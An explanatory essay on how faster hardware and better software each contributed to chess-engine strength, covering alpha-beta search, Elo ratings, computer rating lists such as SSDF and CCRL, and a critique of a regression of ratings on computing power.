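# Hardware and software contributions to progress in chess engines

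## How computing power becomes playing strength in a chess engine

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. The earliest ones, in the 1950s, played like novices, while today's strongest, such as the open-source engine Stockfish, play far better than any human ever has. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) gathered records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that the computing power behind them had grown about a hundred-million-fold. Over the same period, programmers also found better ways to search for moves and judge positions. Researchers have long tried to estimate how much faster hardware and better software each contributed to the rise in playing strength. Their answers disagree, partly because computing power affects playing strength indirectly.

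An engine is distinct from the computer it runs on, but the distinction was not always clear. According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the best machines of the 1980s and 1990s, up to IBM's Deep Blue, carried out board operations directly in hardware. Their successors have mostly been software for general-purpose processors.

### The tree of moves

In a typical position the player to move has 30 to 40 legal moves. Each leads to a new position, where the opponent has about as many replies. These choices form a tree, with the current position at the root, a branch for every move and a node for every position. One move by one side is a ply, a term that Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, traces to the machine-learning pioneer Arthur Samuel. Chess players count one turn for White and one for Black together as a single move, which is two plies.

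Nobody can search this tree to the end of the game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a 40-move game allows some 10^120 variations, so a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. An engine therefore stops at some depth and uses an evaluation function to estimate a score for each position it reaches, without searching further. Shannon's version counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each weak pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each available move. Since 2020 Stockfish has used NNUE, a small neural network, to evaluate positions.

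A chess engine uses a rule called minimax to choose a move from the scores at the bottom of the tree. Shannon's illustration has three moves for White and three replies to each. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest score among its replies. The three moves are therefore worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the one with the highest value, +1. In a deeper tree, the same two steps alternate up to the root, taking the lowest score on Black's turns and the highest on White's.

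A deeper search plays better with the same evaluation function mainly because the function is crude, especially in the middle of a series of captures. In Shannon's example, White captures a queen and is briefly a queen ahead, but Black recaptures on the next ply and the advantage disappears. Searching one more ply corrects the score. A search that stops too early can also lead the engine to play harmful moves, a problem programmers call the horizon effect. Marsland describes a position in which Black's queen is doomed, but Black can delay the loss by giving up four pawns, one after another. After eight plies the queen is still on the board, so an engine that stops there will count it as saved and give the pawns away.

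### Skipping branches

Minimax as it stands wastes most of its effort. Alpha-beta search reaches the same decision while skipping branches that cannot affect it. A tree with two moves for White, A and B, and two replies to each is enough to show how:

| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | first | 3 |
| A | second | 5 |
| B | first | 2 |
| B | second | skipped |

The search evaluates both replies to A and finds that A is worth 3. It then evaluates the first reply to B, which scores 2. Black can now hold B to 2 or less, whatever the other reply is worth. White can already get 3 from A, so the search skips the other reply. The name alpha-beta comes from the two bounds that the search passes down the tree. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to.

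The saving depends on the order in which moves are searched. If the search had started with B, it would have needed both replies to learn that B is worth 2 (assuming the second scores 4), and then both replies to A, for a total of four positions and no saving. Alpha-beta saves work when the best moves come first, so engine programmers have put much effort into guessing which moves those are.

### What one more ply costs

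With b moves in every position, a full search to a depth of d plies ends in b^d positions. Plaat's thesis *Research Re: search & Re-search* applies this to chess, using a speed of a million positions a second, which was fast at the time. At the standard tournament rate of 40 moves in two hours, an engine has three minutes a move, enough to search 180 million positions. With 35 moves in each position, a five-ply search ends in about 53 million positions and a six-ply search in 1,838 million, so the engine can complete five plies but not six.

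Perfectly ordered alpha-beta search needs to examine only about b^(d/2) final positions. The exact count, which Marsland credits to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, is b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1 when d is even; when d is odd, one exponent rounds up and the other rounds down. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, the search has to follow one good move on each of White's turns but every reply on Black's, so the number of positions multiplies on only half the plies. To prove that White can get no more, it follows one good reply for Black and every move for White. The two proofs share one final position, so the formula subtracts 1 to avoid counting it twice. For the tree above, with two moves per turn and two plies, the formula gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, the number of final positions the search visited.

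At 35 moves per position the difference soon becomes enormous:

| Depth in plies | Full search | Perfect alpha-beta | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 613 |
| 6 | 1,838 million | 85,749 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 2,760 trillion | 105 million | 26 million |

Plaat's imaginary machine, with its 180 million positions a move, would now get through ten plies instead of five.

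Real engines came close to this ideal. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) collected figures for four chess programs of the 1980s and early 1990s, whose searches were between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum size. In their own tests, at nodes where a skip was possible and the search below was deep, the first move tried was good enough to let the engine skip the rest more than 90% of the time. They also warned that results from odd search depths overstate an engine's general performance, because going from an even to an odd depth mostly adds positions where every move needs checking anyway, and poor move ordering does little damage there.

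The effective branching factor measures how many times more work a search takes when it goes one ply deeper. It is the number of positions visited at depth d divided by the number at depth d − 1. For a full search it is 35. For perfect alpha-beta it alternates between high and low values, roughly 18 for the ninth ply and 2 for the tenth, but each pair of plies multiplies the work by 35, so the average per ply is the square root of 35, or 5.9. Regan likewise gives about 6 for cutoffs alone, and under 2 once engines also search unpromising moves less deeply.

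If each extra ply multiplies the work by B, the branching factor, a computer k times faster can search log k / log B plies deeper. A tenfold increase in speed therefore adds about two-thirds of a ply at a branching factor of 35, about 1.3 plies at 5.9, and about 3.3 at 2. A better program, with a lower branching factor, gains more depth from the same hardware. These plies are not quite equivalent, since an engine that searches some moves less deeply has not examined everything down to its nominal depth. Speed must grow exponentially for depth to grow linearly, and although each extra ply makes an engine stronger, the gain shrinks as depth increases.

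### Measuring strength

Chess players and engines alike measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is D points above another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts a half. The international chess federation publishes its own conversion table, FIDE (2023), which differs slightly at the wide end:

| Rating difference | Expected score by the formula | FIDE's table |
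|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 57% |
| 200 | 76% | 76% |
| 400 | 91% | 92% |

A player can score 76% over a hundred games by winning 76 and losing 24, or by winning 52 and drawing 48. Under the Elo formula, each additional 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. Elo is therefore a logarithmic scale, so a rating can rise steadily while the factors behind it grow exponentially.

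Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding a thousand points to everyone's rating would leave them unchanged. A rating also depends on the opponents a player earned it against. According to Stockfish's FAQ, engine ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, and the choice of opening positions also shifts the measured differences. Among humans, 2200 is roughly master level, grandmasters need 2500, and the record in Thompson and colleagues' account is Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. They put Stockfish at 3547 in July 2021, 665 points higher, which under the formula gives it an expected score of 98% against Carlsen at his peak. That figure is an extrapolation because, as Regan points out, games between computers do not connect to the human rating system.

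### Hardware, software and adaptation

A hardware gain is the strength an engine adds when the same program runs on a faster computer. A software gain is the strength a newer program adds over an older one on the same computer. It may come from a smaller search tree, a better evaluation function or faster code.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano (2021) distinguished adaptation, which belongs fully to neither hardware nor software. Programmers write for the machines they have, and while some of their improvements help at any speed, others help only, or mainly, on larger and faster computers. How much alpha-beta search improves a chess program depends heavily on the computer running it. It cuts the work by a factor of 18 on a machine limited to two plies, and by a factor of 26 million at ten plies.

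Engine speed is usually measured in nodes per second, the number of positions an engine visits in a second. Stockfish's documentation recommends this measure for comparing runs of the same version, which plays better when it searches more nodes. It cautions that a difference in speed between two versions may not reflect a difference in strength, because a change to the neural network changes how long each node takes. Nodes per second is not a meaningful comparison between different kinds of engine. Leela Chess Zero, as *Matilda* (2026) describes it, uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of alpha-beta, with a neural network that suggests moves to explore and estimates the chance of winning. Compute, the amount of calculation an engine may use for a move or a game, is a better basis for comparing different engines.

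### Two units of progress

Software progress can be measured in Elo points gained at equal compute or as compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older engine's compute must be multiplied to match a newer engine. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" and defined it for the compute used to train AI models. In chess, it applies to the compute used to play.

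If a new version of an engine scores 64% against the old one on the same computer, it is 100 points stronger by the Elo formula. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the old version's time must increase to make the match even. If every doubling of time adds 70 points, the old version needs 100/70, or 1.43, doublings, so the gain is 2^1.43, or about 2.7.

The 70 is the delicate part. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one participant who had run such tests put the value of a doubling at about 300 points when an engine has very little compute, 70 in the range where engines usually operate, and 30 after about ten doublings. These are rough figures, but they are enough to pull the two units apart:

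| Elo points per doubling | Compute-equivalent gain of a 100-point improvement |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1.3 |
| 70 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 10 |

The same 100-point gain can correspond to a quarter more computing power or to ten times as much. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling, which is close to the middle row. But they compared different programs across six decades, so their figure also includes the effect of software improvements.

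Adaptation complicates compute-equivalent gain because the factor can change with the level of play. In an example with made-up numbers, Christiano supposed that a new engine might beat an old one using 1% of the old hardware, a gain of 100, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware to keep up with the new one. On those numbers, a factor of 100 is improvement that would have helped even on the old machine, and the other factor of 100 is adaptation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in language models by treating compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute rather than a single value.

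### Machines and programs

The dates of the main machines and programs come from Thompson and colleagues, Regan, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) and the Computer Chess Index (2026).

| Year | Machine or program |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing's paper program |
| 1957 | Bernstein's program, IBM 704 |
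| 1967 | Mac Hack |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 |
| 1983 | Belle, Cray Blitz |
| 1988 | HiTech, Deep Thought |
| 1997 | Deep Blue |
| 2005 | Hydra |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2, Deep Fritz |
| 2008 | Stockfish |
| 2017 | AlphaZero |
| 2018 | Leela Chess Zero |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 |
| 2026 | Stockfish 18 |

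## What computer rating lists show since 1984

Almost all chess engine ratings come from hobbyists. Since 1984, groups of volunteers have run matches between engines, thousands of games at a time, and published Elo ratings calculated from the results. On the oldest list, the top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3586 at the end of 2023. Whether a list can separate hardware gains from software gains depends on how its testers run the games.

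### Three lists and how they work

The Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, ran its list from 1984 to 2023. The last edition, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), covers 164,540 games by 440 computers. A "computer" means a program on a particular machine, so one program can appear more than once. Each side ran on its own PC, with a slow time control of 40 moves in two hours and then 20 moves in each further hour, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Engines on the newer PCs could use every processor core and could ponder, or calculate during the opponent's turn. Many also had opening books (files of prepared first moves) chosen to suit them. Rebel 16.2, for example, came with its own book by Jeroen Noomen, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). SSDF's standard PC changed over time. *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07* (Sandin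 and Haworth, 2019) lists six, from a 90 MHz Pentium to an eight-core 3.6 GHz Ryzen.

CCRL, short for Computer Chess Rating Lists, works differently. Its volunteers use their own computers, and they adjust the clock so that an engine gets the same amount of computing on each. Under the original rules, a tester first timed the chess program Crafty on a benchmark. The reference machine, a 2.4 GHz Athlon, needed 48 seconds for it and played 40 moves in 40 minutes. A tester whose machine needed s seconds set the clock to

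minutes for 40 moves = 40 × s / 48

CCRL adjusts the time control to the speed of each tester's computer. Under an earlier standard, a machine that took 55 seconds to run the benchmark got 46 minutes. The reference computer is now an Intel i7-4770K, the benchmark program is Stockfish 10, and the standard time control is 40 moves in 15 minutes. A faster computer therefore lets a tester finish more games, but it does not give the engines more computing per game.

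CCRL also switches off pondering and the engines' own books. All engines in a match use the same general book, at most 12 moves deep. The time limits even out hardware differences except the number of processors, because the benchmark uses only one. An engine on four processors gets up to four times the computing, and its rating includes the benefit. CCRL labels such entries, so a careful reader can compare single-processor entries only with each other.

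The third list, CEGT, has separate lists for different speeds. According to Werner (2026), in *CEGT*, the list for 40 moves in four minutes had reached 4.19 million games and 3,357 engines, but it and several others had stopped because they had no administrator.

SSDF gives each rating an error bar showing 95% confidence limits, which, as Sandin and Haworth explain, shrink with the square root of the number of games. On the final SSDF list, Stockfish 16 had 3582 after 200 games, give or take about 50, and Leela Chess Zero had 3586 after 600 games, give or take about 30. These ratings were too close to show which engine was stronger, and their own match ended 20–20. Stockfish versions 13 to 16 all fell between 3556 and 3582, also too close together for SSDF to separate. CCRL plays many more games. Its blitz list had 1.96 million in May, with Stockfish 17.1 on eight processors at 3792, give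 or take 10 (CCRL, 2026). Error bars on either list cover only chance variation in game results, not anything that shifts the ratings of new engines relative to old ones.

### Changing hardware and fixed hardware

When a new engine on a new computer beats an old engine on an old computer, the rating gap reflects both improvements, and the result alone doesn't show how much each contributed. SSDF's list has this problem when it compares engines tested before and after a hardware upgrade. CCRL keeps computing power constant, so a gap between two single-processor entries on one of its lists comes from software.

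It does so at one level of computing power, which may not be the level that matters. In the forum dispute *CCRL Chess Engine Match Standards. How obsolete are they?* (2019), a critic complained that CCRL still measured engines against a processor from 2005 and so could not identify the best engine, since Leela was strongest on modern hardware. A defender answered that CCRL got the relative differences right and that a new time control would hardly change them. That is plausible for engines of similar design but less so for Leela, whose large neural network needs a graphics processor to run well. A fixed old reference machine will undervalue any software adapted to bigger computers in the way Christiano described.

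The SSDF list also shows the effect of hardware alone, because its testers sometimes ran the same engine on two PCs. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) gives ratings for ten engines on both the four-core Q6600 at 2.4 GHz and the eight-core Ryzen at 3.6 GHz. All ten rated higher on the Ryzen, by 16 to 62 points. The average gain is 39 points, with an uncertainty of about 13 if the errors are independent. For five other pairs on the December 2023 list, the average gain is 54 points. Both averages are small for a PC with twice the cores and a 50% faster clock.

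### Fifty points a year and the jump of 2008

The rating of the top engine on SSDF's year-end list rose from 1827 in 1985 to 2935 in 2007. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, described this as fairly smooth progress at 50 points a year. AI Impacts searched the same series for discontinuities, meaning sudden jumps equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress.

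At the end of 2007, Rybka 2.3.1 led the SSDF rating list, running on a PC with a single 1.2 GHz Athlon. A year later, Deep Rybka 3 led on the four-core Q6600, and the top rating was 303 points higher. SSDF had started using a new computer just as a much better engine came out.

Grace separated the effects of hardware and software by comparing SSDF's list with the others. CCRL and CEGT had not changed their hardware, yet their top ratings also jumped when Rybka 3 appeared, so much of the gain came from software. On SSDF's list, the average program gained 120 points at the time of the hardware upgrade, which is roughly how much SSDF's jump exceeded those on the other lists. Subtracting 120 from SSDF's 303-point jump leaves about 183 points for the better program. The split is approximate, since an engine that made good use of four cores would have gained more than the average from the new PC.

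Grace then tried to divide the 120 points among the upgrade's three changes: double the clock speed, four times as many cores, and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. From CCRL's ratings of different Rybka versions, Grace estimated 30 to 60 points for each doubling of processors and about 30 for the move to 64 bits. Quadrupling the cores is two doublings, worth 60 to 120 points, so at most 30 points remain for doubling the clock speed. Grace gave the range for clock speed as 0 to 30 points, and compared these estimates with forum folklore of 60 points for doubling speed and 40 for doubling processors.

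The estimate for speed deserves little weight because it is what remains after subtracting two rough numbers from a third. It is at most half the folklore figure, and the real increase in speed was probably more than twofold, which makes such a small gain harder to believe. On CCRL's Crafty benchmark, a 3.33 GHz Core 2 chip from the same family as the Q6600 took 28 seconds, while the 2.4 GHz reference Athlon took 48. The Core 2 chip therefore did nearly a quarter more work per clock cycle, and the reference Athlon was itself a newer design than SSDF's.

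Grace's comparison of engines on equal hardware is more reliable. On CCRL's list in 2013, Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, had 2892 points and Rybka 4.1 had 3102, a difference of 210 points, although Grace's text gives 204. Komodo CCT, the best engine using the same number of processors, was 256 points above Rybka 1.1. That is a gain of about 37 points a year over seven years on unchanged hardware. But almost all of the gain came in a single jump in 2008, so Grace was wary of applying the rate to other periods.

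The comparison still cast doubt on an older argument. David Levy and Monty Newborn had observed that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained 200 rating points for each extra level of search that faster hardware allowed. Grace pointed out that if hardware explained all of that gain, software would have contributed roughly nothing for eleven years. Grace concluded that hardware accounts for about half of the progress in chess, though the estimates behind this figure are very noisy.

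### Reading the Swedish series between upgrades

SSDF kept the same PC for years at a time, so between upgrades its list behaves like a fixed-hardware list. Its year-end leaders give three long stretches:

| SSDF's standard PC | Years | First leader | Last leader | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2001–2007 | 2709 | 2935 | 38 |
| Q6600, four cores | 2008–2016 | 3238 | 3366 | 16 |
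| Ryzen 1800X, eight cores | 2017–2021 | 3406 | 3578 | 43 |

The top rating rose 869 points from 2001 to 2021. It gained 526 of those points in periods when the PC did not change and the other 343 in the two upgrade years. If hardware supplied 120 points in 2008 and 39 in 2017, it contributed 159 in total, less than a fifth of the gain.

SSDF's leading PC changed in 1997, 1999 and 2001, each time to one with more than double the clock speed, and the top rating rose by 81, 134 and 102 points in those years. In 1996, 1998 and 2000, when the PC stayed the same, it rose by 31, 42 and 13. If software advanced at the same pace in both kinds of year, hardware supplied 231 of the 403 points gained between 1995 and 2001, a little over half. SSDF recalibrated its scale in 2000, so the last few figures are less reliable.

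The hardware and software shares depend on when SSDF bought new computers, which it did late and rarely after 2001, so they don't apply to chess engines in general. A club that replaced its PC every two years would have found a larger share for hardware.

### The top of the lists in 2026

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) quotes CCRL ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela at 40 moves in 15 minutes, as of April 19, 2026. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives results for Stockfish 18 on two other CCRL lists, for games that start with the back-row pieces shuffled. CCRL was just starting to test Stockfish 19 that week.

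| CCRL list | Date in 2026 | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 moves in 15 minutes | April 19 | 3652 | 3444 |
| Blitz, 2 minutes plus 1 second a move | May 16 | 3792 | |
| Fischer Random | September 5 | 4093 | 4080 |
| Chess324 | September 5 | 3829 | |

Stockfish did not become 441 points stronger between April and September. Each list has its own pool of engines and its own zero point.

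Even the gap between the same two engines changes from list to list. Leela is 208 points behind Stockfish in the first row, an expected score of 23%, but only 13 points behind on the Fischer Random list, where it ran on a recent graphics card. On SSDF's final list it was four points ahead. *Diary STC rating list*, a forum list of fast games from early 2026, ranked Leela first. There is no agreed way to equate a graphics card with an ordinary processor, so there is no obvious way for a fixed-hardware list to treat the two engines equally.

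### Why ratings from different eras do not line up

The people who run the lists sometimes change their methods and playing conditions. In CEGT's records, Grace found that all the top engines lost around 200 points at once in early 2012, although every engine available the year before still existed. Graham Banks of CCRL told Grace that some late jumps in CCRL's ratings probably came from experiments with the rating method. A notice that Ferdy reproduced in *CCRL Blitz conditions* announced that from January 2020 the blitz list would move from 40 moves in two minutes to two minutes per game plus one second per move. For a time, the list therefore mixed old engines' ratings from one time control with new engines' ratings from the other.

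Ratings also drift when neither the engine nor its hardware changes. On SSDF's list, Stockfish 11 fell from 3558 points in July 2020 to 3529 in December 2023 on the same PC. Stockfish 12 led at the end of 2020 with 3573 and later slipped to 3547. Selection is part of the reason, because the engine with the highest measured rating is usually a strong engine that has also been lucky, and its rating tends to fall as it plays more games. This luck raises every year's leading rating a little, so it doesn't change the slope of the series much.

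CCRL's testers avoid pairing engines about 400 points or more apart. Such matches measure the gap poorly. At a gap of 800 points, the weaker engine can expect to score 0.3 of a point in CCRL's standard 30-game match, which is hardly distinguishable from the expected score at a gap of 1,000. An engine from the 1990s and one from 2026 can therefore be compared only through a chain of engines in between, and the error grows with each link.

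SSDF's move to the Ryzen in 2017 depended on a link of this kind. A critic named Milos complained in *In case you missed it* that Komodo 11's first rating on the new PC came from about 320 games against two older Komodos and a handful of mostly old rivals, all running on the previous PC. The objection was fair, but the rating changed little, from 3406 at the start to 3397 after 1,394 games.

Frequent draws narrow the rating gaps between the strongest engines. If two engines draw 90% of their games and the stronger one wins the rest, it scores only 55%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of 35 points. As engines approach faultless play, improvements that once brought wins bring more draws, so measured progress slows even if programmers are working as well as ever. CCRL's overall draw rates understate this effect. Its blitz list had 45.9% draws in May 2026, but clumma noted in *CCRL draw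 percentage?* that such figures cover every game ever played at that time control, including those between weak engines. Among the leading engines on the *Diary STC* list, 61.9% of 27,000 games were draws.

Testers can counteract this by starting games from positions that already favour one side, which reduces draws and widens the rating gaps between engines. On the *Diary STC* list White won 31.5% of games and Black only 6.6%, which suggests openings of this sort. Different starting positions can also suit different engines. Halogen 16 is 198 points behind Stockfish 18 on CCRL's Fischer Random list and 121 behind on Chess324. If a list changes its openings as draws become more common, the difference in strength that one rating point represents also changes.

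Points on engine rating lists may not equal points on the human scale. SSDF calibrated its list with games against people in 2000, when its top engine was rated about 2600, and ratings above that level rest on games between engines. AI Impacts dates machines overtaking people to 2006, because Rybka's 2902 on the SSDF list exceeded Garry Kasparov's 2851. That comparison assumes that an SSDF point still equalled a human one. One participant in the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* guessed that a point gained on an engine list equals 0.7 points on the human scale, and perhaps only 0.4 to 0.5 for top engines. If so, a rise of 50 points a year against other engines would be 20 to 35 a year against people.

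### Self-play inflation

Engine developers usually measure progress by playing a new version against an old one. This tends to show larger gains than the same engine makes against varied opponents, an effect known as self-play inflation. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 13, from 2021, was 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3, from 2013, in the Stockfish team's own tests, but 379 points stronger on CCRL's list.

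By the Elo formula, those gaps correspond to expected scores of 97% and 90%. One likely reason for the difference is that two versions of an engine evaluate positions in much the same way. The newer version can do nearly everything the older one can and a little more, so its small advantages decide many games. An unrelated engine has different strengths and weaknesses, so many of the same improvements make no difference against it. The two tests also used different openings and time controls, which may explain part of the difference.

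Software gains therefore look about two-thirds larger here when measured in self-play than when measured on CCRL. The choice of measure also changes how much of the credit goes to hardware. In a match that gave Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing, the extra computing added 189 points, which is 50% of the gap by CCRL's figure and 30% by the Stockfish team's.

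## Regressions of engine strength on computing power

Rating lists measure how strong an engine is, but they don't measure how much calculation it does. Thompson and colleagues paired the ratings of chess programs with their search speeds, with Regan's survey among their sources, and fitted a straight line to 31 observations:

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions per second)

The slope is 242 points for each tenfold increase in speed, with a standard error of 16 and a 95% range of about 210 to 275. The line fits Deep Thought well. Its builders, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), report in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that it searched 750,000 positions a second and had a US rating of 2552. The formula gives a rating of 2500 for that speed.

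Thompson and colleagues also estimated that computing power grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 38%, a year, while ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. Over the 62 years from 1957 to 2019, 38% annual growth compounds to a factor of about 500 million. This is roughly in line with the hundred-million-fold growth they report in one place, but not with the 140-fold growth they report in another.

The paper's main conclusion is that steady gains in strength require exponential growth in computing power, though this depends partly on the unit used to measure strength. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which still used the result in July 2026, converts Elo into Bradley-Terry strength, a scale on which two players' expected scores are proportional to their strengths. It points out that a rating that rises with the logarithm of computing power becomes a power law on this scale. At 242 Elo points per tenfold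 increase in computing power, each such increase multiplies an engine's strength by 10^(242/400), or about four.

### The Deep Blue team's planning figure

Engineers used a similar rule long before the regression. Thompson and colleagues quote a 1995 rule from C. J. Tan, who led IBM's Deep Blue project, that ten times the speed adds 200 rating points.

The team's papers imply somewhat more. When Kasparov beat Deep Thought in 1989, their ratings were about 350 points apart. In *Deep Blue System Overview*, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) thought that studying the machine's games might have made Kasparov effectively another 200 points stronger. They estimated that closing a gap of 550 points would take three more plies, which required increasing the search speed from 700,000 positions a second to at least 150 million. That increase is 2.33 orders of magnitude, so their estimate implies 236 points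 for each.

| Basis | Gain and speed-up | Points per tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tan, 1995 | 200 points for 10 times | 200 |
| Deep Blue plan, 1995 | 550 points for 214 times | 236 |
| Regression, 2022 | | 242 |
| Belle at shallow depths | 200 points for 6 times | 257 |
| Deep Thought's builders, 1990 | 800 points for 1,000 times | 267 |

These figures would support a causal reading of the regression if they all came from running one program at different speeds. A gain of about 240 points from a computer ten times faster would then mean that hardware alone accounts for the whole slope. Only the Belle figure clearly comes from such experiments, and in them the gains fell off beyond eight plies. The 1990 projection extrapolated the relation between speed and strength seen up to then. If it drew on machines with different software, it does not separate the effect of hardware from that of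 software, and neither does the regression.

Deep Thought and HiTech also played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed. Hsu and colleagues suggested several possible reasons. Belle's design was not optimised for greater speed, and deep searches may need different chess knowledge in the evaluation function. They also pointed to selective search, which follows some lines much further than others. It had worked poorly on slow computers but was part of every top program by the late 1980s. If any of these explanations is right, better design accounts for some of the strength gained as machines became faster.

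Deep Blue fell short of the regression line. At its speed of about 200 million positions a second, the line through its predecessors gives a rating of 3087. Regan cites a 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts Deep Blue at only 2700 to 2750. Any rating for Deep Blue is based on few games, but a shortfall of more than 300 points is large.

### What the close fit means

The regression line accounts for 88% of the variance in the programs' ratings (R² = 0.88). This does not show that hardware caused 88% of the progress, though the original abstract suggests such a reading. In it, Thompson and colleagues state that computing power "explains 49%-94% of the performance improvements" in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. The version of the abstract that their university, MIT, posted in January 2023 omits that sentence.

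R² measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever the reason. Two quantities that both rise steadily for sixty years will be closely correlated even if neither affects the other. The date alone predicts chess engine ratings well. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes the rise of the best engines, from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011, as strikingly linear. That is about 38 points a year. Programmers had more experience and better methods each year, as well as faster computers.

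### The bias from leaving out software

Suppose that an engine's rating E depends on its computing power C and on software that improves steadily over time t, measured in years:

E = a + b·log10(C) + s·t

Here b is the true gain from ten times the computing power, and s is the number of points that software adds each year. Suppose also that computing power grows steadily, by g orders of magnitude a year:

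log10(C) = c + g·t

The second equation gives t = (log10(C) − c)/g. Substituting this into the first gives

E = (a − s·c/g) + (b + s/g)·log10(C)

A regression that leaves out time therefore gives a slope of b + s/g instead of b. The extra term, s/g, is the software improvement that occurs, on average, while computing power grows tenfold. At g = 0.14, a tenfold increase takes about seven years, so the slope includes about seven years of software progress.

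For the measured slope of 242, each possible value of b implies a value of s:

| True gain per tenfold computing power (b) | Hardware, points a year | Software, points a year (s) | Hardware share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 242 | 34 | 0 | 100% |
| 200 | 28 | 6 | 83% |
| 150 | 21 | 13 | 62% |
| 100 | 14 | 20 | 41% |
| 0 | 0 | 34 | 0% |

Every row produces the same regression line. If ratings and computing power followed their trends exactly, every row would also have an R² of 1, including the last, where hardware contributes nothing.

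Real programs scatter around the trend, which makes the bias a little smaller. The slope becomes b + r²·s/g, where r is the correlation between the date and the logarithm of computing power. If r² is 0.9 and b is 150, software gains are 14 points a year instead of 13. Each row adds up to 34 points a year, slightly less than the 37.6 that Thompson and colleagues report. Hardware's 21 points in the middle row are 56% of 37.6.

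Grace's method avoids the bias by taking b from outside the historical series. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Grace took the value of a hardware doubling from existing literature and credited software with any improvement that Moore's law did not explain. Across several fields, Grace found software gains 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains, so hardware accounted for 50% to 67% of the total. On the chess line, that range corresponds to a b of about 120 to 160. The result depends on the accuracy of the outside value, and a single value may not be enough, because in matches between copies of one engine, extra time adds less strength the more time the engine already has.

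If b shrank as computers became faster while the overall slope stayed near 242, software must have supplied a growing share of the gain. The regression's average over six decades would then overstate hardware's share in recent years, even if it were right for the whole period.

### The case for a causal reading

Thompson and colleagues give three reasons to think that computing power causes the improvement. Engineers find in experiments that more computing power gives better results. Organisations pay large sums for it, which they would be unlikely to do if it didn't help. The paper also includes statistical tests in an appendix.

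In a June 2022 *MIT News* Q&A, Thompson illustrated the first two points with weather forecasting. Forecasters check that running a model for twice as long improves its predictions, then buy a computer fast enough to finish the longer run in time. Thompson added that when the US weather agency installed a much bigger computer all at once, its forecasts improved sharply.

These arguments establish that b is greater than zero, which nobody in computer chess disputes, but not that it is 242. The purchasing argument is also weaker for chess than for weather, and a footnote in the paper exempts chess after 1997. Deep Blue beat Kasparov that year, and the leading engines soon ran on ordinary PCs that people had bought for other purposes. Chess also offers few clean jumps in hardware like the weather agency's. For example, Deep Thought 2, the interim machine that IBM's team completed in 1991, had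 new processors with more chess knowledge and completely new software.

The appendix contains a more direct test using first differences, which regresses the change in rating from one observation to the next on the change in the logarithm of computing power. A steady software trend raises ratings at every step, however much computing power changed, so the regression's constant term can absorb it. For chess, the slope falls from 242 to 93 (standard error 55), and R² falls from 0.88 to 0.03.

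The estimated b of 93 is too uncertain to support the 38% hardware share it implies, since its 95% range runs from slightly below zero to about 200. Differencing also magnifies errors in the speed figures, which pushes the slope towards zero, and it misses gains that arrive later, once programmers have learned to use a faster machine. The table also oddly lists 82 observations, against 31 in the main regression, and a residual error of 1,767, which in rating points would be three-quarters of the whole rise since 1957. Still, if much of the 242 came from a shared trend, one would expect the slope to fall as it did.

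In the paper's conclusion, Thompson and colleagues make their claim easier to defend by explaining that their estimate of the effect of computing power includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. Thompson told MIT News that nobody just puts an old program on a faster computer, and that users must keep redesigning their algorithms to exploit 10 or 100 times more power. On this reading, the 242 points include the adaptation that Christiano described, and only software gains that would have come without faster computers bias the estimate. The figure is then a reasonable guide to what a field gains when its computers improve and its programmers respond, but a poor one for what an existing engine gains from a new computer.

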